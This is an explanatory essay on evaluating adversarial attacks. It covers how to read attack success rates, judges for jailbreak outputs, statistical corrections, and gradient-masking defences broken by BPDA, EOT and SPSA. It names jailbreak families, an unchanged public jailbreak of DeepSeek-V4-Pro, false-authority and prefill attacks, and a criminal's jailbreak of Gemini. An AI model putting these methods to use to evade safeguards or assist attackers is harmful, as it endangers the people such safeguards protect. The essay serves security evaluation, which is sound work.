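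Large organisations can spread their activity over many accounts. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reports Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. Traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. The operators were collecting training data rather than attacking a classifier, but if an attacker divided a search as long as GCG's 256,000 queries among 3,500 accounts, each account would make only about 73 queries. Anthropic did eventually detect the operation, so using many accounts does not guarantee that an attacker will go unnoticed.

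Monitoring and bans probably make an attack harder but not impossible for most adversaries. A success rate measured offline is a lower bound only for the model, so testers have to run the attack with the service's controls switched on to get a lower bound for the service.

### Attackers who choose easier routes

An adversary who could run the attack may still have no reason to. Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios used to motivate defence papers and found that attackers usually had a simpler option. Many papers described someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. The same person could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which would be more reliable and require no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, malware writers have no reason to limit themselves to small changes in a detector's features when they can rewrite the whole program.

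An attacker's simplest option is to change nothing and hope that the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Some defences make this attack more effective because they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in Pierazzi and colleagues' test set, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 and the hardened one caught 4,108. An attacker who submitted the apps unaltered would have got 10% past the ordinary detector and 31% past the hardened one.

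Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

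This supports the claim that simple tactics are common and still work, but it is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained pages close to the detector's decision boundary. A well-optimised attack could push a page so far past the boundary that the detector would confidently label it harmless, and that page would not have appeared in the sample. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

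More recent reports describe attackers who search systematically without gradients. LBC reported that, according to Anthropic, a hacking group used AI to build a system that detected when security software flagged its malware and rewrote the code until the software stopped flagging it. This adaptive attack only requires knowing whether the detector flags the malware. It also fits what Apruzzese and colleagues say about cost, since repeated rewriting takes less work when it is automated.

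Attackers may care about different resources than the ones researchers measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's attack. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort. FAR.AI's leaderboard, by contrast, ranks models by what a jailbreak would cost an attacker.

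An adversary who picks the best value for money may have a lower success rate than the baseline. Suppose a fraudster has $1,000. The baseline, an optimised attack, costs $100 per attempt and works 80% of the time, while a crude attack costs $1 and works 5% of the time. The fraudster can make 10 optimised attempts and expect about 8 successes, or make 1,000 crude attempts and expect about 50. The fraudster chooses the crude attack, which has a far lower success rate than the baseline but about six times as many victims.

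Easier routes therefore do not make the baseline result an exaggeration of the threat. If attackers pass over an available attack because another one serves the same goal better, they can gain at least as much from the system as a whole as the baseline suggests. The easier routes do change what a defender should fix first. A classifier that withstands subtle changes to stop signs does not help at an intersection where someone has removed the sign. Once the defender has closed the easier routes, however, attackers have more reason to try the attack they had passed over.

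The reply fails when the attack costs more than it could earn and the attacker has no cheaper way to reach the same goal. Apruzzese and colleagues expect that real attackers won't attempt the attack in that case. The vulnerability remains, but it may cause no harm until the attack becomes cheaper or the target more valuable.

### A public jailbreak that worked unchanged

With language models, a real adversary can sometimes run the tested attack with very little extra work. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak, and each succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain.

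| Attack | Overall success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message |
| Text placed at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the reply |

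The public jailbreak had circulated on social media, and FAR.AI used it unchanged. It meets nearly every condition of the dominance argument. Anyone could copy it, the text that worked in the test is what an adversary would send, and it needs no access beyond the user's message. FAR.AI sent it through DeepSeek's official service, so the result reflects any filter the service applied. Longer use might have led to a ban, but a person who runs a downloaded copy has no operator who could ban them. Struppek and colleagues add that developers cannot patch copies already released.

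The other two attacks require control of the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Ordinary users of a chat application cannot edit it, so the 99.6% figures are lower bounds for someone with programming access to the service. Only the public jailbreak gives a lower bound for someone typing into a chat window.

FAR.AI describes these as attacks within reach of low-skill attackers. Its own researchers ran them, so the description rests on how simple the methods are, not on a trial with novices. It is hard to dispute for the public jailbreak, since copying a text takes no skill. 24tv.ua's *Российский хакер взломал Google Gemini, чтобы ограбить криптокошельки*, a Russian-language news report, relays an investigation by the security company Trend Micro into a similar real case, in which a criminal the investigators considered low-skilled stole cryptocurrency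 and passwords. He got Google's Gemini to cooperate using well-known kinds of jailbreak, including a false claim of professional authority, and kept his costs down by rotating 73 stolen access keys.

### What adversaries could do and how often they attack

One criminal shows that somebody had the motive, but not how many others do. A baseline success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it does not measure how many attempts people will make. Estimating that number requires other evidence, and most of what exists is poorly suited to the purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophisticated actors continuously test the company's safeguards. It also says that its cases are the most notable and novel rather than typical, so nobody can calculate a rate of attack from them.

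The frequency matters when a defence has a cost. Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, argued in a separate passage that it is usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. Suppose a defence adds c to the error rate on ordinary inputs and takes g off the error rate under attack, and let π be the share of inputs that come from attackers. The defence reduces the total number of errors if πg is greater than (1 − π)c, which means

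$$\pi > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

In an example the paper reproduces, one form of adversarial training was worth using only if attackers accounted for at least 7.1% of inputs. By this formula, it prevented about 13 errors under attack for each error it added on ordinary inputs. The researchers measured the benefit with a single 10-step attack, so g is uncertain. If a stronger attack showed half the benefit, the defence would be worth using only if attackers accounted for at least about 13% of inputs.

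## Whether the counted successes are real

A success rate is a lower bound on the threat only if the attacks it counts really worked. This is easy to check for an image classifier, because an attack succeeds when the label is wrong, but for a language model a person or a program has to read the output and judge whether the attack succeeded. The judge can count failures as successes, and even a correctly counted success rate can be high by chance if it comes from only a few cases.

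### Eight attacks and three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study from the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, shows how much the number of counted successes can depend on the judge. The researchers ran eight jailbreak attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They tested each attack on each model with 50 requests from AdvBench, a popular list of harmful requests, for a total of 150 cases per attack.

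They applied three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, following scoring instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It classifies the response as a refusal or not and rates how specific and convincing it is. A combined score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as a success.

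| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rephrasing by an attacker model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
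| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful example dialogues (ICA) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack translates each request into four languages with little training text, then translates the answers back into English. It ranks first under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read one Vicuna response to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. A translated request contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

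The judges differ in more than strictness. The trained classifier counted far more successes than the Qwen3 judge for the translation attack, but none for the fiction attack, where the Qwen3 judge counted 56 of 150.

The table doesn't establish the true success rates. The researchers had no human reference labels to check the judges against, and they ran the full experiment only once, on three small models. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided the PAIR attack, so it may have favoured responses to prompts it had helped produce. It counted all 50 persuasive attacks on Vicuna as successes. The low figure for translation is more reliable than the others because the researchers' reading of the responses supports it.

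### Answers that help nobody

Souly and colleagues had met the same problem two years earlier. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and had printed the beginning of an apparently dangerous answer. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the complete responses, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent. They blame judges that check only whether the model refused. Their own score also requires a useful answer:

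$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling.

The StrongREJECT paper compared automated judges with people by having five paid labellers rate 1,361 responses and treating the median rating of each response as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the responses 0.484 too high on average, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.161 too low. The StrongREJECT judge scored them only 0.012 too high, though some of its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, and its average distance from the human rating was 0.077. This check used GPT-4o-mini to apply the judge's instructions, so it does not show how accurate Qwen3-30B was in the October 2026 study.

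Jailbreaks may produce empty answers because they make the model less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best stopped ordinary models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore overstate success most for the attacks it rates highest.

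Whether it is an error to count an empty answer as a success depends on what the tester is claiming. The share of responses without a refusal is a reasonable lower bound on how often an attack stops the model from refusing, but not on how often it gives an attacker useful help. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can measure a judge's accuracy until the tester has said exactly what counts as success. That may differ by subject. According to the October 2026 study, a harassing message can do harm just by existing, whereas instructions may need to be correct and usable to do harm.

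### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two error rates describe a judge. Its sensitivity s is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false-positive rate f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate is on average

$$\text{observed} = s\alpha + f(1-\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{observed} - f}{s - f},$$

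provided that s is greater than f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

If a judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 36% corresponds to a true rate of (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 10%. A system that resisted every attack would still have a reported ASR of 30%. Lee and colleagues use a judge with these error rates as an example, and show that it overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. For a judge that counts a fraction s of real successes and a fraction f of failures as successes, this threshold is f/(f + 1 − s). False positives therefore inflate the reported rate most when few attacks work, as with a weak baseline attack on a well-defended system.

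If the judge has no false positives, the reported rate is sα, which cannot exceed α. Missed successes make the bound looser but do not invalidate it. This justifies the lower-bound claim in the study of purchasing agents described earlier, where nearly all of the scorer's errors were missed successes.

A tester who wants only a lower bound does not need to know the sensitivity. Since s can be at most 1, when the observed rate exceeds f,

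$$\alpha \ge \frac{\text{observed} - f}{1 - f}.$$

With an observed rate of 36% and a false-positive rate of 10%, at least 29% of the attacks worked.

Evaluators have to estimate the false-positive rate from responses that people have labelled, and a small set leaves the estimate uncertain. If a judge wrongly counts 30 of 100 harmless responses as successes, its false-positive rate could plausibly be from 21% to 40%. For the judge with 90% sensitivity, the corrected value of a 36% ASR then lies between 0 and about 21%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that covers both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the test.

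### Error rates that change with the attack

The correction still works if the share of successes differs between the labelled set and the test, as long as s and f are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the test responses differ from the labelled ones, the corrected rate can be biased in a way that the paper's proposed checks would not detect.

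Such differences are likely because jailbreaks change the kind of text a model produces. If the Qwen3 judge was right about the translation attack, keyword matching wrongly counted at least 140 of the 146 failures as successes, a false-positive rate of 96%. For the attack that uses example dialogues, the two judges' totals were close, at 21 and 23 of 150. An error rate measured on one of these attacks would not help correct the count for the other.

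A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues given earlier, a judge that is right 80% of the time reports a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. On a second system with the same true rate, the judge is also right 80% of the time but reports 46%. These figures follow if the judge counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Only the 46% is a valid lower bound, since the 60% exceeds the true rate.

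They also collect cases of misjudged responses from published work. One team noticed that its judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. Another team's judge counted responses as successes when they contained only markers for an unknown word or the end of the text. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may also make a model ramble, and some common judges wrongly classify rambling as compliance.

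Comparing each system with and without an attack removes only part of the problem. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight systems, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. They calibrated a group of language-model judges against human labels and found that such judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. If the judges' sensitivity s and false-positive rate f are the same with and without the attack, the reported difference is s − f times the true one, and so understates it. But if f alone were eight points higher on jailbroken responses, a system whose true rate stayed at 5% would show an increase of 7.6 points.

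There is no evidence that this explains the benchmark's result, but Maple and colleagues list the judges' behaviour as one possible reason three systems appeared safer under attack than without it. They also excluded one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because their judges could not assess it properly.

### Many responses and one judge

When a test counts a request as a success if any of several responses passes, each extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If all K responses are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, it wrongly counts the request with probability

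$$1 - (1-f)^K.$$

With 100 responses per request, even a judge with a false-positive rate of only 1% would produce an ASR of about 63% for a system that never gave a harmful answer. Keeping that figure below 1% would require a false-positive rate of no more than about one in 10,000. Errors that cluster on a few requests inflate the ASR less, because further mistakes on a request already counted do not raise the total.

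The October 2026 study tried this on Llama 2 without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 50 requests once, none of the three judges recorded a success. When they sent each request 100 times, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. The researchers also read the responses themselves and put the ASR at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate made without written criteria. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Repetition probably did produce real successes, but the keyword-matching count was more than twice the researchers' own.

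Choosing the best of several attacks can also overstate their success. Against GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak that Souly and colleagues tested had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74. When they took the highest-scoring of their 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average rose to 0.95. The 0.74 average is enough to support their conclusion that leading models remain highly vulnerable. The rise to 0.95 is less certain, because the highest of 37 scores is more likely than the others to contain an error in the attack's favour.

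Changing the number of responses can also change which attack scores higher. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack first scored 64% and the fiction attack 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fiction attack 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal.

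### Attacks that exploit the judge

The formula for K responses assumes that the judge's errors occur by chance. An optimising attack repeatedly changes its input to raise a score. If the judge supplies that score, text that fools the judge can score as well as text that defeats the model. Even if the judge is wrong about only one ordinary response in a thousand, a search could still find that kind of response and produce it every time.

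When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, their attack had to make the model output a target phrase, but it could also choose the phrase. It soon began repeating one string many times, which worked because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score without revealing anything about the defence. The researchers warn that classifiers used as judges are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand to confirm that none exploited the scoring.

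Checking by hand works well for a lower bound because people only have to read the responses the judge counted as successes. Removing the false ones brings f close to zero. Real successes the judge missed stay uncounted, which can only make the reported rate too low.

In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran for human attackers, software decided whether each attack had worked, and human judges reviewed submissions on appeal. Participants had little reason to appeal when an attack was counted as a success, so the appeals probably corrected missed successes more often than false ones.

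A safeguard that requires less work is to guide the attack with one automated judge and count its successes with another. This helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. The Generation Exploitation study discussed earlier chose responses with one model and judged them with another, but both models were trained the same way on data from the same source. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, choosing responses with the separate model gave an ASR only modestly lower than using the final judge for both tasks. This could mean either that the final judge made few mistakes or that the two models shared them, and the comparison can't show which.

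### From the tested cases to new ones

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate on a test set can be higher than the rate on the wider set of cases it represents. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 of 50 cases drawn at random. The measured ASR is 10%, but an attack with a lower true rate might have been lucky. The exact binomial lower limit is the success rate p at which five or more successes would occur only 5% of the time:

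$$\sum_{k=5}^{50} \binom{50}{k} p^k (1-p)^{50-k} = 0.05$$

The solution is p ≈ 4.0%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds on at least 4% of such cases. The same 10% success rate measured on 500 cases would support a lower limit of about 8%.

Judge error alone can produce several counted successes. If the judge has a 5% false-positive rate, 50 attempts against a system that never fails will still yield five or more counted successes about one time in ten. Five successes in 50 would therefore not show, at the 95% level, that the attack works at all.

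The calculation depends on the number of independent cases, and many test sets contain fewer of these than their size suggests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. The October 2026 study used a shorter version with near-duplicates removed, but three of its 50 requests still concern making explosives. Sending each request 100 times produces 5,000 responses, but to the same 50 requests. Souly and colleagues' own set has 313 requests, which they calculate is enough to estimate an average score to within 0.046 with 90% confidence. They still advise developers to add larger tests before drawing conclusions about a model's robustness.

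### Choosing the best of many attacks

Testers often try many attacks on the same cases and report the most successful one. If that attack breaks 9 of 50 cases, the result holds for those 50, but 18% is probably too high an estimate of its success rate on new cases.

If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and their results on the 50 cases are independent, the best score among them will average about 18.5% by luck alone. The usual 95% lower limit, calculated for the top-scoring attack as if it were the only one run, will exceed the true 10% rate about 39% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

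The simplest fix is to choose the attack on one set of cases and measure it on another. Any luck that helped the attack win on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the second measurement is unbiased. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this in the agent test described earlier, measuring its 81% success rate on held-out tasks. The attack may still search for a different input for each held-out case if that search is part of its normal procedure, but using the held-out results to choose between attacks, adjust their settings or decide when to stop would bias the measurement again.

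A tester with too few cases to split can use a stricter confidence limit. With 20 attacks, the tester divides the permitted 5% error by 20 and calculates each limit at 99.75% confidence. For 9 successes in 50, the lower limit falls from 9.7% to about 6%. This limit is valid even when the attacks tend to succeed on the same cases.

### When no attack succeeds

An attack that never succeeds gives a lower limit of zero, but the test does provide an upper limit on that attack's own success rate. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

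$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. No successes in 50 cases means, with 95% confidence, that the attack works on fewer than about 6% of such cases.

The upper limit applies only to the procedure that the tester ran. For Llama 2 under keyword matching, a limit based on single responses would not have applied to asking 100 times. The limit also rises to about 3/(ns) if the judge catches only a share s of real successes. The trained classifier recorded no successes for the fiction attack in 150 cases, which would put the success rate below about 2% if the classifier missed nothing, but the rate was 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge.

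The rule of three applies only to the attack that was tested. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, on 80 prompt-injection cases. A fixed attack template never worked, which implies that its success rate is below about 4%, but an automated search succeeded in 75% of the cases.

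## When the attack fails but the vulnerability remains

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero can mean that the model is robust or that the attack's search broke down. The longest record of this problem is for image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that researchers have shown to be ineffective, mostly by improving the search.

### How a gradient attack searches

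The fast gradient sign method calculates one gradient and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount. The gradient is an accurate guide to how the loss J changes only close to the original image x, but the method uses it all the way to the edge of the permitted region. This works well if J rises in nearly a straight line over that distance, but if J curves, the model may still label the new image correctly.

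Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It starts at a random point within the cap and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i,y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Proj moves any pixel that has gone past the cap back to it. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the cap is 8 and the step is 3. Three upward steps from 100 would take the pixel to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 105.

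A tester who uses PGD still has to choose the loss and the number of steps. Uesato and colleagues used the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, which is negative when the classifier is wrong. They preferred raw scores to probabilities because raw scores respond more linearly to changes in the image. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as the search needed to converge. They considered the choice of optimiser far less important than taking repeated steps.

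PGD needs a gradient that leads towards an adversarial example, no matter how many steps it takes. Some defences remove this gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking and its repairs

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. It can arise by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and trace the masking to non-differentiable steps, randomness, and very long chains of computation.

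Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, contains a non-differentiable step. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.71 would change the next zero to a one, but raising it to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, so it gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the pixel.

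The repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software calculates a gradient by running the network forwards from input to output and then working backwards to the input. The attacker leaves the forward pass alone and, on the backward pass only, replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in. For digit k of a thermometer code with l levels, the stand-in is a ramp that rises with the pixel value:

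$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

If the step returns almost the same image it received, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can simply pretend on the backward pass that it does nothing. For a classifier f and a preprocessing step g, this means using

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

Using a stand-in on the backward pass makes the gradients slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

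"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" tested the defense with an attack designed for it, which left a network without adversarial training 50% accurate at a perturbation cap of 0.031. An attack that replaced the encoding with a ramp function when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 0% at the same cap and to 1% at about half of it, so the encoding alone had added no measurable robustness.

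Randomness causes a different failure. If a defence changes the image or the network at random on every run, a gradient from one run describes only that run. The repair, Expectation over Transformation, averages the gradient over several draws r₁, …, r_k of the randomness:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off some of a network's units at random, had withstood an attack that took a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. This attack also required fixing a division by numbers close to zero, which had made the gradients explode.

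"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" introduced random resizing and padding as a defence and considered randomness in its own evaluation. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image by a random amount of up to 31 pixels and places it at random within a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible arrangements. The paper attacked a fixed set of 21 arrangements and dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible". Its adversarial images fitted those 21 arrangements and often failed on others. Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh random draws, which avoided the need to try every arrangement, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

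The third cause is a long chain of computation. The gradient through a chain is a product with one factor per stage, so 50 stages that each halve it shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. PixelDefend has such a chain because it repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more typical of the training data before classifying it. For this reason, its inventors thought it impractical to attack the whole system. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the adjustment on the backward pass, and their attack reduced a network's accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9%.

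An attacker can also remove the chain by a change of variables. The idea is to write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence's clean-up step g leaves unchanged:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z)$$

The attack then searches over z, which removes the clean-up step from the calculation. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generative network's own images, so a perfect clean-up would have passed them to the classifier unchanged. The attack failed because the real clean-up was imprecise and altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the digits. Some of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from errors in its own clean-up.

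### Searching without gradients

A tester can also avoid gradients altogether by measuring how the loss changes when the image moves a short distance. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA. At each step it draws a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, adds a small multiple δ of the pattern to the image, subtracts the same amount from the image, and compares the two losses:

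$$g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

Averaged over many patterns, g approximates the direction in which the loss rises. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, and it can detect changes across a small flat patch where the true gradient is zero. It takes a lot of computation, because 100 patterns per step require 200 runs of the classifier. The paper describes gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

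In Uesato and colleagues' results given earlier, SPSA defeated two of the defenses, JPEG compression and PixelDefend. Their PixelDefend figure of about 10% is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA on a slightly different implementation. The other two defenses fell to attacks that used only gradients. Ordinary PGD defeated the denoiser, and averaging gradients over the randomness defeated random resizing.

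Gradient-free search is sometimes weaker than a gradient-based attack. On the adversarially trained network, SPSA left accuracy at 51%, compared with 47% for PGD. Gradient-free search is most useful as a cross-check, because if it lowers accuracy far more than PGD does, that suggests the gradients are unreliable.

Even with a perfect optimiser, an attack fails if its objective is wrong. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flags images with low likelihood under a generative model. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. They then ran PGD on the sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for high likelihood under the generative model. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of the new examples.

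### Nine defences from 2018

To find out how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | What obstructed the gradient | Accuracy under the new evaluation |
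|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Non-differentiable step | 0% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | Non-differentiable steps, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Missing or misleading gradients | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long chain of computation | 9% |
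| Defense-GAN | Long chain of computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | 15% |

The papers used different images and different caps, so the rows are not a ranking. In addition, the detector paper proposed its detector as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

Both defences that kept their claimed robustness train on adversarial examples. The paper on cascade adversarial training reported only 16% accuracy, at a perturbation cap where ordinary adversarial training scored over 70%. The figure was low partly because the paper used a strong attack, which is also why the figure held up when re-examined. This defence would have ranked near the bottom in a comparison of the nine papers' own figures.

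### Thirteen more in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each based on a different idea. They got past all thirteen, reducing their accuracy to well below what the original papers had claimed. The inventors of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

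The new attacks used existing techniques, including PGD, BPDA, averaging over randomness and gradient-free search, and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical". Many inventors had tested their own defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out what needed to change.

One common fault was a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser that always finds the maximum can return an image the defence handles correctly. The paper lists this problem as a theme in five of its thirteen cases. In other cases, the remedy was to attack the whole defence at once, to concentrate on the one component that mattered, or to aim for a particular wrong label.

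A weak attack can also spoil the training of a defence. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the network does not learn to withstand them. Several papers combined a new idea with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

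These results are a problem for anyone who relies on baseline attacks. Simple tools broke all thirteen defences, but only after someone had studied each defence and decided how to use the tools against it. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack as a more reliable baseline

In the same year Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which aims to make the default test stronger by removing the settings that testers get wrong. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, break it down into parts. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD with momentum:

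$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta_i + (1-\eta)(x_i - x_{i-1})$$

Here δ is the direction given by the gradient and η is 0.75, so a quarter of the previous move carries over into the next one. The program adjusts the step size α based on the progress of the search, so the tester does not have to choose it.

The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which can fail on very confident classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 20, the next label 0 and the third −5. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to these scores is already tiny, about 10⁻⁹. Multiplying every score by ten changes no label but shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The other version divides the margin by the spread of the scores. With z for the scores and π₁ and π₃ for the labels with the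 highest and third-highest scores, this loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

In the example it equals −20/25, or −0.8. After the multiplication it is −200/250, which is still −0.8, so a defence can't change it by scaling up its scores.

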